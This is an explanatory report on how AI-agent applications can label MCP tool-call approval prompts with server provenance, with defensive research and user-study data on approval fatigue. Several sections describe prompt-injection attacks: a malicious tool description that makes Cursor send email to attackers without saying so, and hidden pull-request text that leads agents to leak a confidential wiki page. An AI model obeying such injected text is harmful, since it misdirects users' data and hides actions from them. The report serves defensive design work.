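Directories can withdraw listings, so applications that rely on them need to check for removals. Anthropic can remove software from its directory at any time, for reasons that include security concerns. When the official registry removes a server, it changes the server's status to "deleted" but normally leaves the entry readable, so an application that checks only whether an entry exists would miss the removal. According to Model Context Protocol, the registry also won't remove servers merely because they have security vulnerabilities. A listed server may therefore have a known flaw, and to lower the server's trust level for that reason, an application needs another source, such as a vulnerability database.

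When a server's trust level drops, the change should take effect immediately, without waiting for the user to agree. The application should suspend any standing approvals that depended on the basis for trust that no longer holds, and redraw any open prompt. Restoring the level should require new evidence, such as a review, or a decision by whoever granted the permission.

The application also needs to tell the user when a reason for trusting a server no longer holds. The Chrome experiment suggests that hardly anyone will notice if the application only removes a badge. The next prompt could instead state what has changed and what still applies, for example "Issue tracker: removed from Anthropic's directory on 2 December. Your employer still allows it for tickets."

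## Showing which server's content prompted the action

An approval prompt can name the right server and still mislead, as with the ticket that gave a false address for the auditors. Content from the notes server can cause the same problem. Suppose a line in the meeting notes gives a new address for the auditors, and the model proposes sending the quarterly report there through the employer's mail server. The prompt correctly shows "Work mail" but omits the notes server, which is the influencing server here.

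The notes server may be malicious, or it may only have stored a line that an outsider wrote. A server's content can reach the model through its tools' results, as in this case, or through the tool descriptions it supplies.

### Descriptions that steer another server's tools

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated the problem in Cursor using tool descriptions. The researchers connected a trusted server that sends email and a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained instructions about the email tool. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, it sent the email to the attackers' address instead.

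The trusted server sent that email, and the attack didn't require the agent to call the adding tool. The agent never mentioned the change, so the only visible sign was the address in the call's arguments. Users may not see even the address, because in another of Invariant's tests, Cursor's expanded confirmation dialog left out part of the tool's input. A malicious server can also change its description after the user has approved it, and the log will then show only calls to trusted tools.

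Willison connected this kind of attack to the confused deputy problem. Invariant Labs recommended showing tool descriptions to users, pinning each server's version and tools, and controlling how data moves between servers. Comparing the tool list with a stored digest handles pinning, but it doesn't help if the description was malicious from the start. Full descriptions are useful to an IT department reviewing a server, but few employees will read dozens of them before sending an email. An application could also warn the user when one server's description mentions another server's tool. This would catch crude attempts, but an attacker could avoid the warning by describing the tool without naming it. Withholding the descriptions of servers that a task doesn't need is more reliable, because those descriptions then can't influence the model.

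### Hidden text in a pull request

Azure DevOps is a Microsoft service for managing software projects. Its official MCP server lets an agent work there with the user's permissions. In July 2026, The Hacker News reported on an attack that the security company Manifold Security had demonstrated against the server.

The reviewer in the demonstration saw an ordinary pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. Its description contained a comment that the website doesn't display. The MCP server passed the description to the agent, including the hidden comment. The agent then started an automated job in a different project, read a confidential wiki page that the attacker couldn't open, and posted the page's contents as a comment on the pull request, where the attacker could read them. The reviewer had permission to do all of this, so the server didn't block it. Manifold got the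 same result with two agents, Copilot CLI and Claude Code.

Manifold ran the test with automatic approval and no prompts for individual tools, so the test doesn't show that people would approve such calls. A reviewer might well have stopped at a request to run a job in an unrelated project. But the server's name would not have helped, because the Azure DevOps server both supplied the hidden text and executed every call. A useful prompt would have had to identify the source more narrowly, for example "after reading a pull request description by an outside contributor". The application can do this only if the server returns the author and project in a form the application can read.

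Microsoft already had a partial defence called spotlighting, which puts markers around untrusted text so the model can tell it apart from instructions. The server used it for wiki pages and build logs but not for pull request descriptions, and no release had fixed this as of 21 July. Microsoft called the behaviour a known class of AI risk and noted that the attacker needs write access to a project. It advised customers to review proposed changes before asking an AI tool to act on them, but this helps little when the review page hides the text. An approval prompt that links to content the model read should show the text as the model received it.

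### Labelling content by source

A provenance label is a mark the host application attaches to data to record which server it came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft research system that tracks such labels through an agent's work. A label can mark data as trusted or untrusted, or it can list everyone who might have written the data. A list is better for attribution because an approval prompt can display the names.

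The method has four steps:

1. **Label each input.** The application records the source of every message and tool result as it arrives.
2. **Combine the labels.** Anything made from several inputs gets the union of their labels. Data from {employee, notes} and {notes, tracker} becomes {employee, notes, tracker}. The model's output gets the labels of everything the model has read.
3. **Check the sensitive call.** A rule lists the sources allowed to affect the choice of tool, *A*, and those allowed for each argument, *Aᵢ*. If the labels on the proposed call are *L* and *Lᵢ*, the call passes only if *L* ⊆ *A* and every *Lᵢ* ⊆ *Aᵢ*.
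4. **Display what failed.** The application blocks the call or asks the user, and names the sources that the rule didn't allow.

Labels can also protect confidential data by listing the people allowed to read it. Combining two labels keeps only the readers who are on both lists. For example, if the finance team and the auditors may read the report, and the finance team and the lawyers may read the notes, only the finance team may read a text based on both.

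Suppose the employee attaches the report and types the auditors' address. The employee then asks the agent to find the auditors' questions in the notes, email the auditors the report with a covering message, and close the matching ticket. The application lets the agent read freely, but it requires that only the employee's words have affected any call that sends an email or closes a ticket.

| Call | Executing server | Sources the model has read | Result |
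|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the notes | Meeting notes | Employee | Runs |
| 2. Send the email | Work mail | Employee, Meeting notes | Fails the check, so the application asks |
| 3. Find the ticket | Issue tracker | Employee, Meeting notes, Work mail | Runs |
| 4. Close the ticket | Issue tracker | Employee and all three servers | Fails the check, so the application asks |

Work mail is in the third label only because the model read that server's confirmation that the email was sent. By the fourth call, the label contains every connected server, and a prompt that listed them all would give the employee almost no information. The labels correctly record what the model was exposed to, which isn't necessarily what caused the call. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that labelling the model's output this way is safe but may be overly cautious.

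### Keeping outside text away from the model

FIDES reduces the problem by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the main model only the variables' names. The main model can pass a variable to a tool. It can also have a second model, which has no tools, summarise the contents or answer a question about them. FIDES can limit that answer to yes or no, which leaves an attacker very little room for instructions.

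In the example, the main model would decide to send the email without having read the notes. The employee typed the address, and only the covering message would carry the notes server's label. Costa and colleagues suggest nearly the same rule for a send_message tool, where the decision to send and the recipient must be trusted but the message may draw on untrusted text. The second call would then pass without a prompt. The fourth would too, if the rule let the issue tracker supply its own ticket numbers.

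If the application had taken the address from the notes instead of from what the employee typed, the address would carry the label "Meeting notes" and the call would fail. The prompt could then show "from Meeting notes" beside the address. That is more useful than a line about the whole call, and it is reliable because the application copied the address from the variable.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and a set of planted attacks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a plain agent and none against FIDES with its checks on. But FIDES completed only between 41% and 59% of the tasks, depending on the setting, while the plain agent completed between 70% and 99%. The stronger model o1 raised FIDES's result on travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so the gap would probably be smaller with a current model.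 Some failures would remain, because several banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the checks are meant to prevent, and these are good occasions to ask the user.

CaMeL, another research system from 2025, is stricter. It plans the whole task from the user's request before reading any outside data, so an application built this way could truthfully report that no tool result had affected the choice of tool. But it couldn't handle a request such as "do what the ticket asks". He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, found that CaMeL stopped every attack they tried, but with about a 20% drop in completed tasks and five times as many tokens (the units of text by which companies charge for models).

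Neither system would have stopped the attack on Cursor, because both treat tool descriptions as trusted. The formal model behind FIDES allows a label on the tool list, but its planners mark the list as trusted. If an application instead labelled each description with its server, every call would carry the name of every connected server from the start.

### Asking only when the labels fail

The usual alternative to labels is to ask before every action with consequences. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, measured how many of those requests labels can save. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, is built on FIDES and also tells the model about the labels and rules, so that it can plan around them. They counted the approval requests on the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed, and the share of tasks it could complete without any. These are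 the results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Agent | Approval requests | Tasks completed with no request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| The same agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

The labels and hiding content account for most of the reduction in requests, and PRUDENTIA's planning adds only a little more. The planning mattered more with o4-mini, where PRUDENTIA made 19.2 requests compared with 36.8 for FIDES, though PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

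PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, or vouch for it, before the model reads it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals, but the user has to judge everything in the email at once. A reviewer asked to endorse the pull request in the Azure DevOps case would have seen nothing wrong on the website and vouched for the hidden comment too. Endorsement is reasonable for short content that the prompt shows in full, but risky for anything longer.

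No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve harmless requests and stop malicious ones, so the figures measure only how often the agent asks for approval. They suggest that prompts display the labels and the origin of the data, but leave the interface design to future work.

Users also have little say in the labels. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 systems that let users influence an agent's permissions. It found that in those that use labels, users can often label their own request but not outside data or tools. An employee who keeps the auditors' contact details in the notes would have no way to tell the application that this is normal.

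### Estimating which input caused a call

Labels show only which servers' content the model was exposed to, so several research groups have tried to estimate which content caused the call. Asking the model why it proposed the call is the easiest method, but doesn't produce evidence of the cause. He and colleagues point out that a model that has followed malicious instructions can produce a plausible justification for what it did. An approval prompt should therefore leave out the model's explanation or clearly mark it as the model's own text.

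Other methods change the input and observe the effect on the call. *CausalArmor* (2026) removes each input in turn and intervenes when an untrusted one supports a sensitive call more strongly than the user's request does. AttriGuard (He et al.) reruns the agent with a version of the outside content that keeps the information but weakens any instructions. If the agent no longer proposes the call, AttriGuard treats the content as the likely cause and blocks the call.

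In tests, no fixed attacks succeeded against AttriGuard, but agents using it completed about 3% fewer tasks and used about twice as many tokens. When attackers knew how it worked and could adjust their text over many attempts, 6.6% of attacks succeeded with Google's Gemini 2.5, compared with at least 29.5% for the other defences in that test.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method for finding the cause of a failure afterwards by rerunning an agent's work from different steps and estimating how much each step affected the outcome, with confidence intervals. In one artificial case, the outcome was bad only if two steps both failed. The method gave them nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45, and the total was very close to the correct value. Real cases have no known correct value to compare against, so this test shows that the calculation works but not how accurate it is for an ordinary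 agent.

The best accuracy figures come from Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*. They wrote 1,396 questions about actions that agents had taken. Two questions about the same action can have different answers. For example, the rule that allowed a cancellation may come from one step and the booking number from another. In their system, three small models rank the earlier steps by how much they seem to matter to the question, and another model settles disagreements.

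On 1,041 questions held back for testing, the system found the right source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models in the comparison, found it 60.4% of the time, and newer models may do better. The histories seem to have averaged about 40 steps, so 64.5% is far better than guessing. An approval prompt needs to show only the server, which should be easier to identify than the exact step. Still, the system was wrong about a third of the time and took around seven seconds per question. Liu and colleagues caution that it traces evidence in the visible history and doesn't establish what happened inside the model.

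### Influence and permission

Even a perfect estimate of influence would not settle whether the user should approve the action. When a user asks an agent to pay Alice, the agent may have to get her account number from a banking tool. The number influences the payment, but the user chose Alice. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) presents 24 cases built around this distinction. The action and the user's permission stay the same, and the only change is whether a needed value comes from the user or from a legitimate tool.

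They scored the cases with a reconstruction of CausalArmor's method, using each of two models. With both models, the authorised action looked more like an attack in all 24 cases when the value came from the tool. Unauthorised actions scored worse overall, but with the threshold set high enough to avoid any false alarms, the method caught only 25% of them with one model and 37.5% with the other.

AttriGuard also had trouble with these cases. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This seems inconsistent with the 3% loss that He and colleagues measured, but the 24 cases were built to be difficult, and ordinary tasks rely less on a single value from a tool. AttriGuard did better when Ahad and colleagues let the agent continue to the end of 14 more natural tasks. With conflicting text in the tool results, the unauthorised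 outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it.

An influence score can therefore be useful alongside other defences but still be a poor basis for a warning. If the employee keeps the auditors' real address in the notes, the notes server will influence the email just as strongly as if the address were false. The application can't distinguish a real address from a false one, but the employee may be able to if the prompt shows the address and its source.

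### What to show and what to block

An application should ask when the user is likely to know something it doesn't, and block when the user's answer shouldn't matter.

| What the application has found | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Only the employee's request and allowed sources came before the call | Use the ordinary prompt |
| The model read another server's content, but the employee typed the important details | Add a line naming that server |
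| The recipient, amount or file came from another server | Ask, and show the source beside that detail |
| The call would break a rule that the employee can't waive | Block it and name the rule |
| The labels fail and nobody is present to answer | Block it |

Under these rules, the application would ask the user before emailing an address from the notes, but would still refuse to send the quarterly report to the notes server.

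The prompt should state only what the application can verify. "After reading content from Meeting notes" gives the order of events, which is true even if the notes made no difference. "Because of", "based on" and "requested by" all imply that the content caused the action. For a particular detail, the application can often make a stronger statement, such as "This address is in Meeting notes but not in your request", because it can check both texts. It should do this itself rather than rely on the model.

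A prompt can leave out the line about other servers, but it shouldn't replace it with "No other server influenced this", because tool descriptions from every connected server may have reached the model. Content can also lose its label, for example if the agent saves part of the notes to a file and another server reads that file the next day.

When a label contains many servers, the prompt should first name those that supplied an important detail, then any others that failed the check, with the full list one click away. Starting each new task with an empty conversation keeps that list short. A causal estimate could help rank the servers, but the application shouldn't use it to remove any, because at the accuracy Liu and colleagues measured, a prompt that named only the most likely source would often leave out the one that mattered.

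## What people do with approval prompts

Naming the right servers in an approval prompt doesn't help a user who clicks Allow without looking. To stop a bad call, the user has to read the prompt, understand how the request relates to the task, and refuse. Most research on how people do this with agents is from 2026, and older studies of phones and computers cover some of what it leaves out.

### How often users say yes

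Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite an earlier figure of 93% for the same product.

Neither figure proves that people have stopped reading. Most of the requests are probably harmless, and if only 2% deserved a refusal, a careful user would still approve 98%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. But people may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, which is a less likely reason for refusing a single command.

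Many users arrange to see fewer prompts or none. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. These users won't see the server's name for the calls they have exempted, however well a designer words the prompt.

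*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of mishaps with files that agents were handling, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell the user enough. For example, a prompt to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The sample includes only mishaps that people reported, and none that a prompt prevented, so it doesn't show how often either problem occurs.

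### How attention declines

Habituation is a weakening response to something that recurs. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) warned that people who face too many security decisions in harmless situations may start approving every request without considering the consequences. Approval fatigue is the same effect in people who supervise agents.

Anthropic ran the largest experiment on how people respond to an agent's approval prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when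 it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Most people in this test approved the dangerous command even though the prompt displayed it, which is strong evidence that putting the right information in a dialog isn't enough. The exact percentages are less certain, because the testers had no projects of their own at stake and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. People who reach 50 prompts in a session may also click faster to begin with, so repetition may not explain the whole decline.

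Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it used the study to support its auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action instead of the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. New sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in auto mode since August 2026, so many Claude Code users see fewer prompts than the testers did and may be more attentive to the ones that remain.

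*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Because it tracks the same people over time, it avoids comparing fast clickers with slow ones. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. The proposed changes had not become smaller, and approvals of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period.

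Those comparisons make habituation a good explanation, though reviewers might also have learned which of an agent's changes they could trust. The decline could well be steeper with approval prompts, because they interrupt people who want to get on with something else, whereas code reviewers expect to spend time looking for faults.

Many people admit that they don't read permission requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (some chose more than one answer). A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people tend to overrate their own care. One interviewee complained that having to click something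 "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

The survey also suggests that attention depends on the request. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they look more closely when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. An average reading rate might therefore understate how carefully people treat sensitive actions. Still, more than four in five testers in Anthropic's test approved clearly dangerous commands.

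*Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study of MCP users, found similar behavior in interviews with 20 people, mostly students, researchers, developers and security staff. Nine with practical experience of MCP said that after the first few uses they had stopped examining warnings and permission requests in detail. Five had got into the habit of approving everything automatically.

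Users had trouble with permission requests before AI agents existed. The slides for *How to Ask for Permission*, by Felt, Egelman and colleagues, cite a 2012 study in which 42% of participants had never noticed Android's permissions. Android then listed them on a screen during installation, which is easier to overlook than a dialog that stops the agent's work. But noticing a dialog doesn't ensure that people judge it correctly. The same slides cite a 2010 experiment in which 95% of participants consented to fake versions of the Windows dialog that asks before a program gets administrator rights.

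### Approving after reading

People also approve requests they have read. Yan studied this in August 2026 with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

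Yan compared three ways of handling permissions. One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. For another 44, an automated reviewer let eight actions run and passed the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, to the participant. The remaining 35 wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

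The people with their own rules blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions. Their share was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the automated reviewer, but that difference was not reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. The rules did reduce the number of prompts from 18 to about 11.

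The rules protected people poorly mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and they often said yes when the assistant asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that ran in this group, users approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

| Unwanted action, and share of prompts approved | Approval of every action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
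|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

In the last column, people saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask". Those who chose "never" were probably the most cautious, and leaving them out raises the approval rate. The overall comparison includes their automatic refusals, and the group as a whole still blocked least. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment. Among the people recruited before that, the gap from per-action approval was slightly larger, at 25.0 points.

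The differences between rows suggest that participants read the prompts. In the group asked to approve every action, 30 of 34 people allowed the call to the airport but only seven allowed the public post. If they had been clicking without reading, the two figures would have been about the same. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each prompt, and the session lasted around 11 minutes, so they had little time to grow tired.

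Participants may have wanted some of these actions. A call to confirm a flight is useful even if nobody asked for it, and the study involved no real money or messages. Approving a call that sends a report to the wrong server is a different kind of mistake, because the user would object if they knew. Yan's results are therefore better evidence of how readily people accept an agent's suggestions than of how often they miss a wrong detail. They also show that feeling in control is a poor guide to safety, since participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control.

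People also approve too much because they misunderstand what a task needs. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to make 20 decisions each about sharing personal data with an assistant's tools. Five of the requests included data that the task didn't need, and every question carried a warning that this might happen. The participants had also said which data they thought the assistant would need.

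When people wrongly believed that a piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. When they correctly judged it unnecessary, they still shared it about 38% of the time. The participants were responding to imagined situations, and the researchers had first asked them about privacy to put them on their guard, so people might share even more in ordinary use.

In the quarterly report example, an employee might notice "Meeting notes" in the prompt and still approve the call, assuming that the agent has to go through the notes server to reach the auditors. A correct name prevents the error only if the user already knows, or learns from the prompt, that this server shouldn't receive the report.

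### When the prompt gives better evidence

The information in a prompt can change decisions, at least when people have time to read it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) divided 80 volunteers evenly among four prompt designs. Each person judged six legitimate requests and six that broke the user's instructions.

In one scenario, similar to the quarterly report case, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

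| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

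Hossain and colleagues found that unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the first design to the last, while legitimate approvals fell by about six points. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The effect of the final step, which only reorganised the facts, is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 points in its favour, but the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The study had only 20 people per design, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance.

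Participants also only had to judge prompts, and half of the requests were unsafe. In ordinary work, almost every request is legitimate, so people have much less reason to look. The better prompts also took 33 seconds each, so 50 of them would occupy a user for more than 27 minutes.

Some of the unsafe requests were easier to spot because the fault was visible in the request itself, such as a recipient the user had prohibited. Participants still approved 10 of 40 of these with the log and 7 of 40 with the linked version, so evidently even people who read carefully with the evidence in front of them approve some wrong recipients. These numbers are small, but they are the nearest available measure of how often a reader might miss a wrong server.

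### Whether people can use a server's name

A server's name helps people only if they have some idea which servers to trust, and Song and colleagues found little sign that they do. They asked 20 participants to choose servers for a travel-planning agent from an imitation public directory of 13 MCP servers, four of them malicious. Fifteen participants (75%) picked at least one malicious server. Participants chose 3.15 servers on average, and someone choosing three at random would pick at least one malicious server about 71% of the time, so they did no better than chance. The comparison is rough because some servers suited the task better than others.

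Song and colleagues then revealed that four servers were malicious and asked participants to find them. Eight people found none. The only one who found all four was a developer and security specialist with more than five years' experience, and even this participant admitted to approving everything by default after checking the first couple of prompts.

The malicious servers had plausible names and descriptions, and most participants who detected any relied on the source code, which an approval prompt can't show. So a server's name might do little to help users spot an unfamiliar malicious server. The name should be more useful when the user knows both servers and the application has picked the wrong one. In the quarterly report example, the employee only has to notice that "Meeting notes" isn't "Work mail".

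There is some direct evidence that naming the source of what people see can help. A malicious phone app can cover another app's screen with a copy and collect whatever the user types. Bianchi and colleagues (2015) added an indicator to Android's navigation bar that named the company behind the app on the screen, such as "PayPal, Inc." In a study with 308 people, participants with the indicator detected significantly more of these attacks than those without it.

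In the Chrome experiment, hiding company names from the address bar barely changed what people did. That experiment observed ordinary browsing on genuine sites, while Bianchi and colleagues measured how well people could detect attacks. The apparent conflict between the results disappears if people can use a source name when they have reason to look for one and mostly ignore it otherwise. An approval prompt falls between these situations because it asks for a decision but usually gives no reason for suspicion.

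No published experiment seems to have changed only the server's name in an agent's approval prompt and measured what people decided. The closest is *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), which changes only the app making the request and keeps the dialog's permission, justification, layout and buttons the same. This is the right design, but the decisions come from AI agents operating a phone. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) likewise tests approval screens on scripts and language models, so neither paper can show what a tired person would do.

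The studies with people don't fill this gap. Yan put technical tool names in a pop-up that participants had to open, and gave all three groups the same description of each action. Wu and colleagues report decisions by tool. In travel tasks, people chose "always share" for 43.9% of requests involving a calendar and 17.8% of those involving a cloud drive, but the drive always supplied documents such as passport scans, so the type of data could explain the whole difference. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.0% said they are more likely to grant a request when they trust the tool or its vendor. That suggests the name matters to people, though the result is self-reported.

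A designer can therefore reasonably expect some users who read the server's name to act on it, since people do respond to recipients, arguments and company names. Nobody knows how large the effect is, or whether a name is more useful than an equally prominent line about the data. The high approval rates mostly measure whether people look at all, so they aren't good evidence that names are useless.

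### What better labels can achieve

A calculation with invented figures shows how reading and noticing combine. Suppose that users read one prompt in five, and that three readers in four spot a wrong server and refuse the call. The share of bad calls they stop is then:

0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15, or 15%

Out of 100 calls to the wrong server, users approve 80 without reading the prompt and another five after reading it but missing the error.

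| Prompt | Prompts read | Readers who spot the wrong server | Bad calls stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No server name and no other clue | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Server name, as in the example | 20% | 75% | 15% |
| A label that no reader misses | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| The ordinary label, with twice as much reading | 40% | 75% | 30% |

Adding the server's name adds 15 percentage points, while perfecting it adds at most another five. Doubling the share of prompts that people read would add 15. A team whose product doesn't name the server should start by adding the name, but a team whose product already names it clearly will gain more from getting people to read more of the prompts.

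The invented figures are not absurd. In Anthropic's test, people stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If almost everyone who read a dangerous command recognised the danger, people were reading about one prompt in seven, and about one in 20 late in a long session. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, participants refused three quarters of the requests whose fault was visible when they had the log. Neither study tested server names, so the figures for a real product could be quite different.

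The average also doesn't show whether every user reads some of the prompts or a few users read all of them. Suppose a bad server makes five calls to the same user. If every user reads a random fifth of the prompts, the chance of stopping at least one call is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. If one user in five reads every prompt and the others read none, the chance is only about 20%, because the same people miss every call. In the quarterly report example, even the 56% chance gives little protection, because the first call already contains the whole report.

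As long as users read only one prompt in five, better labels alone can't stop more than 20% of the bad calls. To stop more, a designer has to show fewer prompts, so that people read a larger share of them, or have the application block bad calls without asking.

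## Writing the prompt and limiting what an approval covers

A designer who wants people to read a larger share of the prompts should first decide which calls need one, then write the prompts, and then limit what the application may do after a user clicks Allow.

### Which calls run, ask or stop

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a university lecture on agent systems, sorts actions by how far their effects reach and whether anyone can reverse them:

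| Effects | Examples | Default |
|---|---|---|
| None, only reading | Read a code repository, inspect logs | Run |
| Local and reversible | Edit a working copy, run tests | Run, and keep a record of the changes |
| Shared and reversible | Draft a change for colleagues | Run, and notify the user |
| Outside consequences | Send an email, publish grades | Ask for approval of the exact action |
| Irreversible or destructive | Delete data, replace a master key | Require two people or an emergency procedure |

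These defaults suit a code repository better than a mailbox, where even reading can be a sensitive action.

For notifications, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests showing a message that doesn't interrupt the user and allowing a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. The application has to hold the call until that time is up, because once it sends the call, the server has the data.

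Where an action takes effect can matter more than what type of action it is. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where agents run scientific workflows. The agents may edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but they must ask before writing elsewhere in the home folder, because such a write could change their own permission settings. Submitting a workflow always triggers a prompt, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine shell commands.

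In the quarterly report example, the application would search the meeting notes without asking, ask before emailing anyone outside the company, and refuse to pass the report to the notes server, which also spares the user a prompt. Hossain and colleagues tested automatic blocking with software that tracks where each file's contents came from and compares every action with the user's instructions. Two small language models carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs under attack without blocking, and in six and seven with it. Blocking also reduced the number of legitimate tasks each model completed by four out of 120. But when the software had incomplete records and blocked any action it couldn't evaluate, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest passing uncertain cases to the user and stating which evidence is missing.

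Expanding the list of calls that may run without a prompt would cut needless prompts but let more misuse through. The prototype in *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) runs a shell command without a prompt only if the command looks harmless and uses a tool from a trusted list. Of 1,330 known ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, it let 10.0% through, always by way of a trusted tool. Of 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87.0% as impossible to inspect, mostly because the tool wasn't on the list. MCP tools may be easier to sort than shell commands because each has a defined set of arguments, but the trade-off remains.

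Rules that apply to single calls also miss an agent that makes many small ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* describes ASU, an experimental gateway between an agent and its tools. By default, ASU asks again after five consequential actions or $200 of spending within ten minutes. It shows one prompt at a time in each session and stops accepting requests after three refusals. In trials with a simulated user, a flood of requests always got an approval without these limits, and still got one 45% to 60% of the time with them. The gateway's designers also advise against skipping a prompt because the agent claims that the user asked for the action.

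### The order of the contents

People who skim a dialog mostly read the top of it, so the facts most likely to change the decision should come first:

1. The effect, in ordinary words, and whether the user can undo it.
2. Every recipient or target.
3. The executing server, with the main ground for trusting it.
4. The account the server will use.
5. Any other server whose content supplied an important detail.
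6. All the arguments, one click away.

The prompt names the server third because the server's importance depends on the effect and the recipient. An employee who has just read that the call sends the quarterly report has a reason to care which server receives it.

The application should write its own description of a tool call's effect, using a template for each familiar kind of tool. For an unfamiliar tool, it can show the tool's name and a general warning, such as "this tool may send data to outside services". Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether the user can recover from an action. This is easy when the application keeps its own backup of a file. When only the server can reverse the action, the prompt should attribute the assurance that the user can recover to the server.

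When the application can't find out which account the server will use for a call that sends something or spends money, it should show "Account: not known". If the line is missing, users will probably assume the call uses their own account.

If the user set a limit for the task, such as "summary totals only", the prompt should quote it word for word near the top. Hossain and colleagues did this in their best-performing design and added one sentence explaining what the pending action and the earlier steps would achieve together. They warn that users may rely too much on such a sentence when it is wrong, so each claim in it should link to the recorded steps behind it.

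If a prompt keeps a call's arguments one click away, users must be able to open them before they approve the call. In July 2026, users of Cursor 3.10 found that its prompts named an MCP tool but no longer showed the arguments. In the forum thread *Can not see call args in mcp tool calls*, one user describes being asked to approve a database command through Supabase's server and being able to read it only after it had run. Cursor's staff confirmed the fault and suggested asking the agent to state the arguments first. This is a weak substitute because the agent may then make a different call from the one it stated. In August, about a month later, a user reported that version 3.15.12 had restored the arguments.

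### Text the application vouches for and text it passes on

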